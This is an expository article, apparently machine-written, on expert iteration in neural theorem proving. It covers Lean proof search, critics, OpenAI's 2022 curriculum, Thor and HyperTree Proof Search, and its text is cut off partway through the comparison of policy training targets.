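# Expert iteration in neural theorem proving and what prover policies internalize

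## Proof search, expert iteration and three meanings of "internalize"

Expert iteration trains a neural network on the results of a search that the network guides. The network proposes moves, a slower search program tries them out and finds solutions, and those solutions become the network's next training data. In the 2020s researchers have used the method to build programs that prove mathematical theorems, often in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The best known of these programs is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together they scored at the level of a silver medallist.

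When expert iteration works, each round produces a network that proves more theorems with less search. The network has evidently taken over some of the search program's work, and people often say it has "internalized" the search. That word can mean at least three things, which lead to different expectations about what the network can do on an unfamiliar problem without search. The distinction also matters outside mathematics, because the same method can train a model to propose hypotheses or theories that a separate program scores.

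### A proof in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs as code. It represents each proof as a single expression called a proof term. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, describe how a small trusted program, the kernel, checks that this expression proves the theorem. Writing proof terms by hand is tedious, so people mostly write tactics, short commands that build the term. At every point Lean displays the current goals, which are statements that still need a proof, each with the hypotheses available for proving it. A tactic either closes a goal or replaces it with new ones, and when no goals remain, the kernel checks the finished term. A model can therefore guess at tactics without any risk that Lean accepts a false proof, as long as the kernel is sound.

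Lample, Lachaux and colleagues illustrate this in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) with a proof that, for natural numbers, if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. The hypothesis n ≤ m is named h₀. The proof is by induction on k and takes four tactics, written here in Lean 3, the version then in use.

| Goal | Tactic | Goals left behind |
|---|---|---|
| n + k ≤ m + k | `induction k` | n + 0 ≤ m + 0, and n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1 |
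| n + 0 ≤ m + 0 | `exact h₀` | none |
| n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1 | `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` | n + k ≤ m + k |
| n + k ≤ m + k | `exact k_ih` | none |

The third tactic uses a library theorem to drop the "+ 1" from both sides of an inequality. The goal in the last row looks just like the one in the first, but the induction has added a hypothesis, `k_ih`, which is exactly the statement to be proved. The proof is a tree because the induction produces two goals, and both must be proved.

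A tactic can fail in two ways. Lean may reject it, as it would reject `exact h₀` at the start, because h₀ states n ≤ m, which is not the goal. Lean may also accept a tactic that leaves a goal impossible to prove. For example, going from n + k to m + k by way of m leaves two goals, n + k ≤ m and m ≤ m + k. The step is logically valid, but n + k ≤ m is false whenever n equals m and k is positive, so it can't be proved. Lample and colleagues contrast this with chess and Go, where a weak move doesn't necessarily lose the game and exploring it can still be informative. In theorem proving, such dead ends are frequent and use up the search budget.

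### Policy, critic and search

The policy is a language model that takes the text of a goal and proposes a tactic. It is usually trained first to imitate human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of formal mathematics. Unlike a chess program, which can list every legal move, the prover cannot list every possible tactic, because a tactic may contain any mathematical expression, including one that appears nowhere in the goal. So the prover samples a handful of tactics from the policy, runs them in Lean and records the resulting goals, a step called an expansion.

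Many provers add a critic, a model that estimates how promising a goal is, though the quantity it estimates varies. The critic of Lample and colleagues estimates the probability that the prover can prove the goal. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) sort goals into eleven classes by expected proof length, with one class for goals that the search never proved. AlphaProof's critic predicts the number of tactics in the longest branch of the remaining proof. The policy and critic are often one network with two kinds of output.

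The simplest way to use these models is best-first search, which Han and colleagues implemented inside Lean. The program keeps a queue of partial proofs ordered by score. It takes the highest-scoring one, gets tactics from the policy, runs them, and adds each resulting partial proof to the queue with its own score. It stops when a proof is complete, the queue is empty or the budget runs out. The score can come from a critic or, without one, from the probability the policy assigns to the whole sequence of tactics so far. This probability can only fall as a proof gets longer, and the search can keep switching between partial proofs without finishing any.

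Monte Carlo tree search, which came to theorem proving from board games, divides its effort differently. It repeats three phases. First it walks down the tree from the theorem, choosing a tactic at each goal, until it reaches goals that it has not expanded yet. Then it expands them. Then it carries the critic's estimates for the new goals back up the tree and updates the averages along the way. A common rule for choosing a tactic t during the walk is to take the one with the highest value of

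score(t) = Q(t) + c · P(t) · √N / (1 + N(t))

where Q(t) is the average estimated value of the goals that t led to, P(t) is the probability the policy gives to t, N(t) is the number of earlier visits to t, N is the number of visits to all tactics at this goal together, and c is a constant. Take c = 1 and nine visits so far. Tactic A has a policy probability of 0.8, eight visits and a disappointing average value of 0.1, which gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 3/9, or about 0.37. Tactic B has a probability of only 0.1, one visit and a value of 0.3, which gives 0.3 + 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.45. The search goes to B, although the policy preferred A eight to one. In this way evidence from the search gradually overrules the policy's first guess.

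The method needed some changes for proofs, because a tactic that leaves two goals helps only if both can be proved. Lample and colleagues multiply the goals' values, so a tactic that leaves goals valued at 0.9 and 0.5 is worth 0.45. AlphaProof instead gives the tactic the value of the harder goal and concentrates its search on that goal. A prover can also keep its whole search tree open until the end, whereas a chess program must eventually commit to a move.

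### Expert iteration

The name "expert iteration" comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which studied the board game Hex. Anthony and his colleagues called the tree search the expert and the neural network the apprentice, and compared them to deliberate analysis and intuition. They first trained a network to imitate a plain Monte Carlo tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without lookahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search. They then used a network trained this way to guide the search, and the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

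So imitation had produced a fast network about as strong as the slow search it copied. That network made a much stronger search possible, which a new network could then imitate. DeepMind independently developed the same idea for AlphaGo Zero, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended it to chess and shogi in the program AlphaZero.

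For theorem proving, the loop looks like this:

1. Train a policy on human-written proofs, so that it can write valid tactics at all.
2. Collect a large set of formal statements. They need no proofs.
3. Run a proof search on the statements with the current policy, and with the critic if there is one.
4. Keep the proofs that Lean accepts, and break each into pairs of a goal and the tactic that the proof used there.
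5. Train the policy on these pairs, usually mixed with human proofs. Train the critic on goals that the searches visited, including ones they failed to prove.
6. Go back to step 3 with the new models.

The loop is recognizably the same across these systems, but its details and names differ. Polu and colleagues work in separate rounds and fine-tune the same base model afresh in each. Lample and colleagues update the model used in their searches every five minutes and call this online training, reserving "expert iteration" for the version in rounds. Hubert and colleagues use the term reinforcement learning. *Aristotle* (2025) describes the tree search of another Olympiad-level prover as being in the spirit of both expert iteration and AlphaZero.

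Step 2 has a weak point. A game program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover has only the statements its builders supply. If those are all too hard, no proofs come out of step 4 and there is nothing to train on. Polu and colleagues make this the central problem of their paper and address it by supplying statements of widely varied difficulty.

Step 4 hides a departure from AlphaZero that bears directly on what a policy can absorb. AlphaZero's network outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of the game's result. Training minimizes

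(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, the last term merely keeps the network's parameters θ small, and π(a) is the search's own distribution over moves, which comes from its visit counts. The middle term pulls the policy towards that whole distribution. If the search spent 60% of its visits on one move, 35% on another and 5% on a third, the policy learns to give them roughly those probabilities. It learns that the runner-up was close.

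This extra information helps somewhat. Anthony and colleagues trained one Hex network on the visit distribution and another only on the move the search chose. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.7% and 47.0%, but the one trained on the distribution was stronger by about 50 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 57% against the other.

Most provers drop this information. AlphaProof's policy trains only on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs. Lample and colleagues keep only the shortest or fastest proof that a search found. They also tested a target modelled on AlphaZero's, which did worse. If a search makes 500 expansions and finds a proof of five tactics, the policy receives five pairs of goal and tactic. The dead ends, comparisons and returns to earlier goals are all left out, except for what is included in the critic's training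 data. A network might still develop some way of comparing alternatives if that helped it predict the right tactic, but the policy's training data contain no examples of such comparisons.

### A proof of five steps

Suppose a theorem has exactly one proof, five tactics long, and the policy writes the right tactic at each of the five goals with probability p. Suppose also that wrong tactics can be detected immediately. The raw policy, with no tree search and no second attempt, must get all five tactics right, so it succeeds with probability p⁵. A search that samples eight tactics at each goal needs only one of the eight to be right each time, so it succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − p)⁸)⁵.

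| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw policy, one attempt | 0.03% | 7.8% |
| Raw policy, eight separate attempts | 0.26% | 47.7% |
| Search with eight samples per goal | 40% | 99.7% |

If expert iteration raises p from 0.2 to 0.6, the raw policy's success rate rises about 240-fold, from one proof in 3,125 attempts to one in 13, because the threefold gain per step compounds over five steps. The policy guesses tactics much better, but it still reads a goal, writes one tactic and goes on to the next goal, without ever comparing two tactics or going back.

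The middle row allows a fairer comparison, since eight separate attempts and the search both use at most 40 tactics. At p = 0.2 the search succeeds about 150 times as often, because it keeps each correct step it finds, while each separate attempt starts over. At p = 0.6 it succeeds only about twice as often. Better guessing would therefore be enough to explain a finding that a trained prover hardly needs its tree search any more.

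On real theorems, a search will do worse than the table suggests if it takes many detours like the one through m in the induction example, which was a wrong tactic that Lean accepted. On the other hand, most theorems have more than one proof, which helps the search. The probability p also varies from goal to goal. If it is 0.9 at four of the goals and 0.01 at the fifth, the search succeeds less than 8% of the time, however easy the other four are. A search with a fixed number of samples rarely finds a tactic that the policy hardly ever proposes. Such steps may well be the ones where a proof needs an idea from outside the goal, such as an intermediate lemma or a specific number that satisfies a condition.

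### What a policy might absorb

The policy in the example has absorbed the results of search, so tactics that once took many expansions to find are now its likely first proposals. It would be evidence of this in a real prover if the raw policy proved more theorems than before on statements outside its training data, or if a search guided by the policy needed fewer expansions to reach the same solve rate. Hubert and colleagues observed the second in AlphaProof and concluded that the network was "internalizing effective proof strategies". This is convincing evidence of better proposals but not of anything more, because the five-step policy would pass the same test.

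Many recent provers can also search in text. They write out reasoning in ordinary language before or between proof attempts, where they can try an idea, reject it and take up another. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes recent provers as "sometimes replacing explicit search with model-internal reasoning". Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, class several of the same provers, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, as users of chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out. This reasoning is internal in the sense that no outside program runs a tree search, but it can still be read in the model's output.

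The reasoning text counts as search only if it contains alternatives that the model raised and then dropped, and if those alternatives affect whether the model finds a proof. Researchers can test for that effect by limiting the length of the reasoning, or cutting out the false starts, and checking whether the same model then proves fewer theorems. Reading the transcript is not enough, because the model may have learned from its training data to write as if it were changing its mind, even in proofs it would have found anyway.

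In internal search, the network would compare alternative continuations within its own computation before writing the first symbol of a tactic, so the search would leave no transcript. Solve rates cannot show whether this happens, because a network that recognizes the right tactic from similar goals could have the same solve rate. The evidence has to come from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Interpretability researchers would need to find activations that represent a tactic the network considered but did not write, or the goals that would have followed from it. They would then need to alter those activations and show that the network's choice changes in the direction they predicted.

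A network can also learn to predict how Lean will respond to a tactic, an ability that is easy to mistake for search. A step-prover generates one tactic at a time and receives the actual goals from Lean after each one. A whole-proof prover generates the complete proof before Lean checks any of it, so, as Kripner and Straka point out, it has to predict the goals that will remain after each tactic. It can do this well while following a single line of proof and never considering an alternative. Internal search would need some of the same ability, though, because comparing two tactics by their consequences requires an estimate of those consequences.

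### What counts as an attempt

The usual measure of a prover is pass@k, the share of problems that it solves in at least one of k attempts. Pass@1 is often very different from the raw policy's performance, because one attempt can be an entire search. For Polu and colleagues, an attempt is a best-first search of up to 512 expansions with eight sampled tactics in each, so pass@1 can involve more than 4,000 tactics. Lample and colleagues report pass@64 for Lean, which means 64 complete tree searches per theorem. For a whole-proof prover, an attempt is one written proof. Kripner and Straka cite a pass@32 of 88.1% for one such prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, on the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition mathematics. In the five-step example, the raw policy's 0.03% and the search's 40% could both be reported as pass@1 for the same model on the same theorem.

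The newest systems apply the term "pass@1" even more loosely. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, compare provers in which a program lets a general language model work with Lean over many rounds. Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan within an attempt, and AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work, yet the papers on both report pass@1. In their own system, h1, the model edits a Lean file, receives errors, submits the file and summarizes what went wrong after each rejection, until a proof passes or the money runs out. Its longest successful single attempt took 95 hours of active work, and one successful attempt went through 1,123 summaries. Moalla and colleagues conclude that pass@1 is now a curve that rises with the budget rather than a single number, and they plot solve rates against cost.

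Some papers also give a cumulative pass rate, the share of problems that the system solved at least once during the whole training run. This rate can considerably overstate a model's ability, because a theorem proved only once, on the 200th try, counts as solved even if the final policy could not prove it again. Polu and colleagues ran 16 searches per statement in each round of their evaluation, so they describe the cumulative rate after k rounds as a noisy version of pass@16k. After eight rounds, that is 128 searches by a series of different models. In the first day of one Lean run by Lample and colleagues, the system tried each statement in one of its training sets about 250 times on average.

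## OpenAI's expert iteration in Lean, 2020 to 2022

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, the OpenAI prover from which the later Lean systems descend. GPT-f worked in Metamath, a proof assistant with only one kind of proof step. The prover picks a theorem from the library and substitutes expressions for its variables so that the conclusion matches the goal. The theorem's hypotheses then become the new goals. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, it can use the rule that A = B and B = C imply A = C. The goal fixes A and C, but the prover has to come up with B (the proof in the library uses 4 + 1). Polu and Sutskever used a language model as the policy because it can write such expressions.

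GPT-f already used a simple version of the loop. Polu and Sutskever twice ran it on its training theorems, added the proofs it found to its training data and retrained it. In one version, they trained only the policy on data from the searches. In the other, they also trained a critic to predict whether the search would prove a goal, and used its predictions to decide which goal to expand next. The table gives the share of about 1,000 held-out theorems that each version proved, with four searches per theorem and 128 expansions of 32 samples in each search.

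| Model size | Before the loop | Two rounds, policy only | Two rounds, policy and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 34.8% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| 774 million parameters | 42.6% | 43.2% | 47.2% |

The larger model gained almost nothing from training on its own proofs, then gained four points when a critic guided the search. The smaller model gained more from its own proofs than from the critic. Polu and Sutskever's label "policy only" means there was no critic, but they still used tree search for every result in the table, so none of the results show how well the policy performs without search. For the larger model, most of the loop's benefit seems to have come from better choices about which goals to expand.

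The work then moved to Lean, where Han and colleagues faced a shortage of human proofs to train on. They addressed it with proof artifact co-training. Many Lean tactics are small search programs, and the finished proof term records what they found. The method turns these proof terms into nine extra training tasks, such as predicting the next lemma or filling in a missing piece of a proof term. Training on these alongside ordinary tactic prediction raised the share of test theorems proved from 32.2% to 48.4%. Han and colleagues described this as an instance of a general principle that one should exchange search for training signal wherever possible. They also warned that a prover limited to a fixed set of theorems would eventually run out of new things to learn from.

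### The loop of 2022

Polu and colleagues took up that problem with a 774-million-parameter model trained on two tasks. In the proof-step task, the model reads the theorem's name and the current goals and writes the next tactic. The name hints at where the theorem sits in Mathlib, and so at which lemmas are available. In the proof-size task, the model reads the same text and writes a single letter from A to K, one for each of eleven proof-length buckets. Bucket 0 holds the unproved goals, and bucket 1 holds those whose proofs took more than 20 tactics. Buckets 2 to 10 divide the shorter proofs, with the shortest in bucket 10.

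This second task is the critic. If the model gives bucket b the probability p(b), the value of a goal is

v = (0 · p(0) + 1 · p(1) + … + 10 · p(10)) / 10

and the search always expands the goal with the highest value. Suppose the model thinks a goal is equally likely to be unprovable or to have a fairly short proof, in bucket 8. The value is then 0.4, the same as for a goal that certainly belongs in bucket 4. A long proof and a doubtful one count against a goal in the same way. The buckets worked slightly better than GPT-f's plain prediction of success or failure, with 56.3% against 55.6% on held-out Mathlib theorems.

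In each round, the prover ran one search (up to 512 expansions of eight tactics) for each of about 25,000 Mathlib training statements. Polu and colleagues kept the tactics from the proofs it found and all the goals visited in the successful searches. They labelled each goal with the length of its proof or as unproved. They added this to the data from all earlier rounds and the human proofs, removed duplicates from the whole collection, and trained on it for one pass.

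Removing duplicates across rounds was important for keeping the loop stable. Without it, a theorem solved the same way in eight rounds would contribute the same steps eight times, and the model would learn mostly to repeat what it already did well. If a goal had proofs of several lengths, OpenAI kept the shortest length for the critic.

Every round started from the same base model, which had been trained on human proofs, with no data from search. One round could therefore affect the next only through the collected data, so anything the final model learned from search came from pairs of a goal and a tactic, or of a goal and a proof length. By the end, the model had generated more than 90% of its training data.

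The base model had no critic, so before the first full round Polu and colleagues ran one set of searches ordered by the policy's probabilities. They used the results to train the first model that could both propose proof steps and act as a critic. This raised the share of held-out Mathlib theorems proved in a single search from 46.7% to 56.3%, a larger gain than the next eight rounds combined. They credit the critic for most of the gain, which fits the GPT-f results, although the new model had also trained on newly found proofs. On competition problems from miniF2F, the same step made almost no difference (28.4% before and 28.5% after), apparently because a critic trained on Mathlib goals was of little use on other kinds of goals.

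### What eight rounds added

The next table compares that first model with two models from the end of the loop. One had searched only on Mathlib statements. The other had also searched on 5,600 computer-generated inequalities and 327 competition-style exercises that people had written in Lean without proofs. As before, each attempt is a complete tree search.

| Problems and model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
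|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib validation, first model | 56.3% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| Mathlib validation, after the Mathlib loop | 62.6% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| miniF2F validation, first model | 28.5% | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| miniF2F validation, after the Mathlib loop | 31.3% | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| miniF2F validation, after the full curriculum | 33.6% | 41.2% | 47.3% |
| miniF2F test, first model | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
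| miniF2F test, after the full curriculum | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

OpenAI's announcement, *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), gives a headline score of 41.2% on miniF2F. That score is for the validation half of the benchmark, with eight searches per problem, and the matching figure on the test half is 34.5%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, lists a result of 243 out of 244 test problems for a later system, Seed-Prover.

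The Mathlib scores probably also overstate the models' ability a little. Polu and colleagues split Mathlib at random, following Han and colleagues, who point out that a test theorem can then appear as a lemma in a training proof. Han and colleagues' own model proved 48.4% of the theorems in its random test split but 37.1% of 2,807 theorems added to Mathlib later, although they attribute the drop to unfamiliar definitions. The overlap matters less for comparing models before and after expert iteration, since both had the same advantage.

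On Mathlib, expert iteration raised the score by 6.3 points with a single search and by 3.8 points with 64 searches. We'd expect this if the policy had learned to propose early what it used to propose only after many tries. But I wouldn't rely too heavily on the difference, because the 64-search score had less room to rise.

The loop recovered a net share of about 14% of the theorems that the first model missed with one search, and about the same share of those it missed with 64. The miniF2F results are inconclusive. With the full curriculum, going from one search to 64 raised the gain from 5.1 to 6.1 points on the validation half but lowered it from 3.7 to 3.0 on the test half, and one point is only two or three problems.

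The same table allows a rough comparison of training and search. On Mathlib, the trained model with one search per theorem proved fewer theorems than the first model with eight (62.6% against 66.3%), and with eight searches it proved fewer than the first model with 64 (70.7% against 72.0%). Eight rounds of training therefore helped less than running eight times as many searches. The full curriculum did better on miniF2F validation problems, where eight searches with the trained model matched 64 with the first. The full run took about 2,000 days of computing on one A100, a data-centre chip. The same compute could have run roughly 480,000 searches, so the training is worthwhile only for someone with a great many theorems to prove.

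### Searching without retraining

Polu and colleagues also ran a control in which the first model searched for repeated rounds without any retraining. The retrained version's lead in cumulative pass rate grew steadily. Because that version also used more compute to search the training statements and retrain its model, they fitted a curve to the control's results and shifted it to estimate what the control would have reached with the same total compute. Expert iteration still improved faster.

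The adjusted curve is an extrapolation, because nobody ran those extra searches. The cumulative rate also gives the retrained version an advantage, because models with different training may succeed on different theorems. Polu acknowledged part of this in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, an online discussion among Lean users that Bailey (2022) opened. He wrote that a retrained model might fail on a theorem that had already been proved, and that the prover had found some hard proofs only once in the whole process, though many searches with the latest model would usually find them again. The pass@k figures in the table avoid this problem, since each comes from a single model, and they still show a gain.

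The loop also shortened the proofs. The number of training statements the prover could prove rose from 17,390 (67.8%) to 19,476 (76.0%), while the average length of its proofs fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. Shorter proofs make theorems easier to prove even if the policy gets no better at predicting each tactic. If each tactic has a 0.6 chance of being right, cutting 0.8 tactics from a proof raises the chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt by about half. The critic favored shorter proofs because it gave higher values to goals with short proofs. So the policy may have learned easier proofs as well as getting better at predicting the tactics in the old ones.

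### The synthetic inequalities

Mathlib's training statements come with human proofs, which the model had already seen. To test whether expert iteration could progress to harder problems without such help, Polu and colleagues wrote a program that generates inequalities of controlled difficulty. It starts from well-known results, such as the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and combines them, for example by adding or multiplying two inequalities. One setting controls the number of combining steps, up to six, and another controls how complicated the expressions are. The researchers generated 100 statements for each of 56 pairs of settings and gave the model human proofs for only 100 separate, easy examples, each with one combining step.

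The number of combining steps determined most of the difficulty. At the hardest level, with six combining steps, expert iteration proved only six of the 800 inequalities, and the control proved none. The model had seen no proof of anything that deep, and the retrained versions could only have reached these proofs by building on the easier inequalities they had proved themselves.

Polu and colleagues describe the hardest level as completely out of reach for search alone, but the experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Each statement got one search per round, so the control shows only that a handful of searches per inequality was not enough. Thousands might have found proofs. Later experiments used far more attempts to test whether this kind of training adds new proofs or only makes the model more likely to produce proofs it could already find.

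Deep inequalities need the same sort of step as shallow ones, only more of them, so the policy can begin to prove them without a new kind of reasoning. In a seven-step version of the earlier five-step example, again with eight samples at each step, a policy that proposes the right tactic 5% of the time succeeds in about one search in 2,000. If practice on shallower inequalities raises the 5% to 15%, it succeeds in about one search in nine. A modest improvement in each guess can therefore turn a level with no successes into one with a few.

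### Where the work went

All these figures come from a policy working with a tree search and a critic, so none measures the policy alone. The policy and the critic also learned together in every round, and the results don't separate their contributions. Running the last policy with the first critic, and the first policy with the last critic, would have helped separate them. Sampling a single tactic per goal, without backtracking, would have measured the raw policy directly.

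The proofs give a better idea of what the policy had learned to contribute. One of the competition problems, from the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that the sides a, b and c of a triangle satisfy

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

The model proved it with one tactic, `nlinarith`, which searches for a proof of an inequality. The model supplied the hints that the squares of b − a, c − b and a − c are not negative, along with a redundant hint for the square of c − a. `nlinarith` needs such hints to succeed, and none of these squares appears in the goal, so the policy had to supply them. `nlinarith` then did the algebra. A powerful tactic like this can also reduce average proof length by replacing several simple ones. Some of the work then moves into Lean's automation, and the policy only has to choose when to call it.

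OpenAI's announcement also presented a proof about two functions, f and g, as evidence that the model could chain several non-trivial steps. Bailey noticed that the Lean version had a typing mistake, with f written where g should have been. The mistake makes the hypotheses contradict each other at x = 0, the value that the model's proof supplies. Lean checked the proof correctly, but it cannot check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. Polu agreed that the mistake made a supposedly challenging problem trivial, and OpenAI added a footnote.

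The policy also learned to take useless steps from the proofs that search produced. Polu and colleagues found that the model's proofs often contained such steps, such as moving a hypothesis into the goal and straight back out. A search can succeed despite these steps, and when it does, they become training examples along with the rest of the proof. Polu said in the discussion with Lean users that the team was looking into removing them before training.

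Polu and colleagues thought the main limitation was that their models could not chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of mathematical reasoning with this search procedure. The models did propose intermediate lemmas, but these were mostly shallow and changed little about the proof. OpenAI said publicly that the prover was still very far from matching the best students and solved hard olympiad problems only occasionally. These results are roughly what one would expect from a policy that proposes single steps well and relies on a fixed-budget search to combine them.

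### Thor: adding a search program instead

*Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar score a few months later with a nearly opposite method. It used Isabelle, another proof assistant, whose Sledgehammer tool sends a goal and hundreds of possibly relevant library facts to several automated provers. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer picks out the facts used and rebuilds the proof in Isabelle. Language models of the time were bad at choosing facts from a huge library, so wherever Sledgehammer could finish a step in the training proofs, Jiang and colleagues replaced that step with a marker that means "call Sledgehammer here". The model learned when to call Sledgehammer, which then chose the facts.

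| miniF2F test, one search per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (Lean) | 24.6% | 29.6% |
| Thor (Isabelle) | 24.2% | 29.9% |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that Thor helps about as much as expert iteration and needs far fewer resources. They estimated that repeating OpenAI's expert iteration in Isabelle would take 100 hours of human work to write the statements and 500 hours on Google's TPU chips. On the test half, the final scores differ by less than one problem. On the validation half, expert iteration scored 33.6% and Thor 28.3%, but Jiang and colleagues treat the test half as decisive because developers can use the validation half to choose between models.

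The "before" figure for expert iteration, however, comes from an earlier model with less pre-training and a smaller search budget. Polu and colleagues' own first model, a better baseline, scored 25.9%, so the loop itself added 3.7 points rather than 5.0. The proof assistants and the language models also differ, which makes it hard to say which method is better. Still, Thor reached a similar score by handing more of the work to a search program, which shows that a benchmark score is a poor guide to how the work is divided between the language model and search.

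The two methods also work together. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) started from Thor's prover and used a language model, Codex, to translate 3,908 competition problems into Isabelle, so this time nobody had to formalize the practice problems by hand. Of the translations, 3,363 were valid Isabelle statements. The prover proved 782 of them in the first round and, after retraining, 1,011 in the second. Two rounds of training on these proofs raised its miniF2F test score from 29.9% to 35.2%. Sledgehammer was available throughout, so the policy evidently learned something that the tool did not already provide.

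## HyperTree Proof Search: which parts of a search are worth copying

OpenAI's loop trained the policy on every step of the proofs it found, including useless ones. Later in 2022, Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta AI, compared training a policy on different parts of its own searches. They named their prover Evariste and its search algorithm HyperTree Proof Search. They used Lean, Metamath and a small proof assistant of their own called Equations. Most of the comparisons are in Metamath and Equations, because Lean searches take so much processor time.

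### Searching a whole proof at once

In a board game, each pass of Monte Carlo tree search follows a single line of play. In a proof, a tactic can leave several goals, and the search designed by Lample and colleagues goes down into all of them. Each pass therefore selects an entire partial proof, with one tactic for each goal, down to goals that the prover has not expanded yet. Proving all of those would complete the proof. The computation stays manageable because most tactics leave only one or two goals. Lample and colleagues decided against adapting the game version by imagining an opponent who always picks the harder goal, because such a search can neglect a goal that looks easy but is impossible.

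The prover then expands the selected goals. A goal counts as solved if one of its tactics closes it or leaves only solved goals. It counts as invalid if every sampled tactic fails or leads to an invalid goal, and the prover deletes tactics that lead to invalid goals. All other goals stay open. If two tactics lead to the same goal, the prover stores that goal once, so it needs only one proof.

Lample and colleagues illustrate a single pass with a theorem g and three tactics. The search has tried t₀ and t₁ once each, with values of 0.3 and 0.5 respectively, and has not tried t₂.

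1. Selection: the search picks t₁, which leaves the goals g₀ and g₁. At g₀ it picks a tactic that leaves g₂ and g₃, and at g₁ one that leaves g₄. The partial proof now ends in g₂, g₃ and g₄.
2. Expansion: the policy proposes tactics for these three goals. One of them closes g₂, which gets the value 1. The other two goals stay open, and the critic puts the chance of proving them at 0.1 for g₃ and 0.4 for g₄.
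3. Back-propagation: each goal's value is the product of the values of the goals below it. So g₀ gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, g₁ gets 0.4, and g gets 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The program adds 0.04 to the total for t₁, which is now 0.54 over two visits, an average of 0.27.

The average for t₁ was 0.5 before this pass and is now slightly below t₀'s. An untried tactic counts as 0.5 by default, so if the policy gives all three tactics equal probability, the next pass will try t₂. One bad goal, g₃, was enough to turn the search away from t₁, even though g₂ is finished and g₄ looks manageable.

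Multiplying the values assumes that the goals are independent, which Lample and colleagues accept for simplicity. It also gives lower values to partial proofs with many open goals. If six open goals each have a 90% chance of being proved, their combined value is 0.53. OpenAI trained its critic on proof length, so it favored short proofs, and here the multiplication creates a similar preference.

### What each model learns from a search

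Suppose t₂ leaves two goals and a later pass closes each with one tactic. The theorem now has a proof of three tactics, and the policy gets three training examples, each pairing a goal in the proof with the tactic used on it. It gets no example from t₁, or even from the correct tactic that closed g₂, because neither is part of the proof.

If the search finds several proofs of the theorem, the program keeps a minimal one. In Metamath and Equations this is the proof with the fewest steps, and in Lean the one whose tactics take the least processor time. A search that finds no proof contributes nothing to the policy's training.

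The critic learns from much more of the search. Its target is 1 for solved goals, including g₂, and 0 for invalid ones. For an open goal the search visited often, the target is the average value of the tactic the search favors there. Information about the failed branches therefore gets into the training data, but only as estimates of how promising a goal is. Those estimates depend on the prover as well as the mathematics, since a true goal counts as invalid if the policy proposed only bad tactics for it.

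The two models share all their weights, so they are less separate than they sound. A special symbol makes the network estimate how likely a goal is to be proved instead of writing a tactic. Training the critic on dead ends therefore also changes the network that proposes tactics. Lample and colleagues did not measure whether this improves the proposals.

### Five ways to train the policy

Lample and colleagues compared training targets in Metamath and Equations. In Equations, a tactic applies one elementary rule, such as A + B = B + A, at a chosen place in an expression. They first trained the model on randomly generated theorems, which it soon proved without fail. They then had it practice on 160 real identities, such as cosh(3x) = 4cosh(x)³ − 3cosh(x), with no proofs to learn from. These are hard to prove because the model can use only the elementary rules, not theorems such as sin²x +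 cos²x = 1. Even for (x − y) − (x + y) + 2y = 0, Lample and colleagues' proof takes 22 steps.

The target modelled on AlphaZero's uses every goal that the search visited often enough, proved or not. At each goal, the policy learns to choose among the tactics that the search rated highly, in proportion to the weight the search gave each one. The other four targets use only proofs. They differ in whether they include proofs of the original theorem alone or of every goal solved along the way, and whether they keep all the proofs or only minimal ones.

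| What the policy learns from | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or generated proofs only, no searches | 61.0% | 55.8% | at most 36% |
| AlphaZero-style target | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Minimal proofs of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
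| Minimal proofs of every solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

The Metamath figures are pass@8, where each attempt is a complete tree search. The Equations figures are cumulative pass rates. The first row comes from Lample and colleagues' main experiments, and the others come from smaller runs made for this comparison.

On Equations, nearly all of the benefit came from discarding the longer proofs. All the proofs were correct, so the harm came from their detours. Detours are easy to make in Equations because the prover can apply many of the rules in either direction. The model's first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin(x) had 353 steps and the shortest it found during training had 69, so most of the steps a policy would learn from the first proof are unnecessary.

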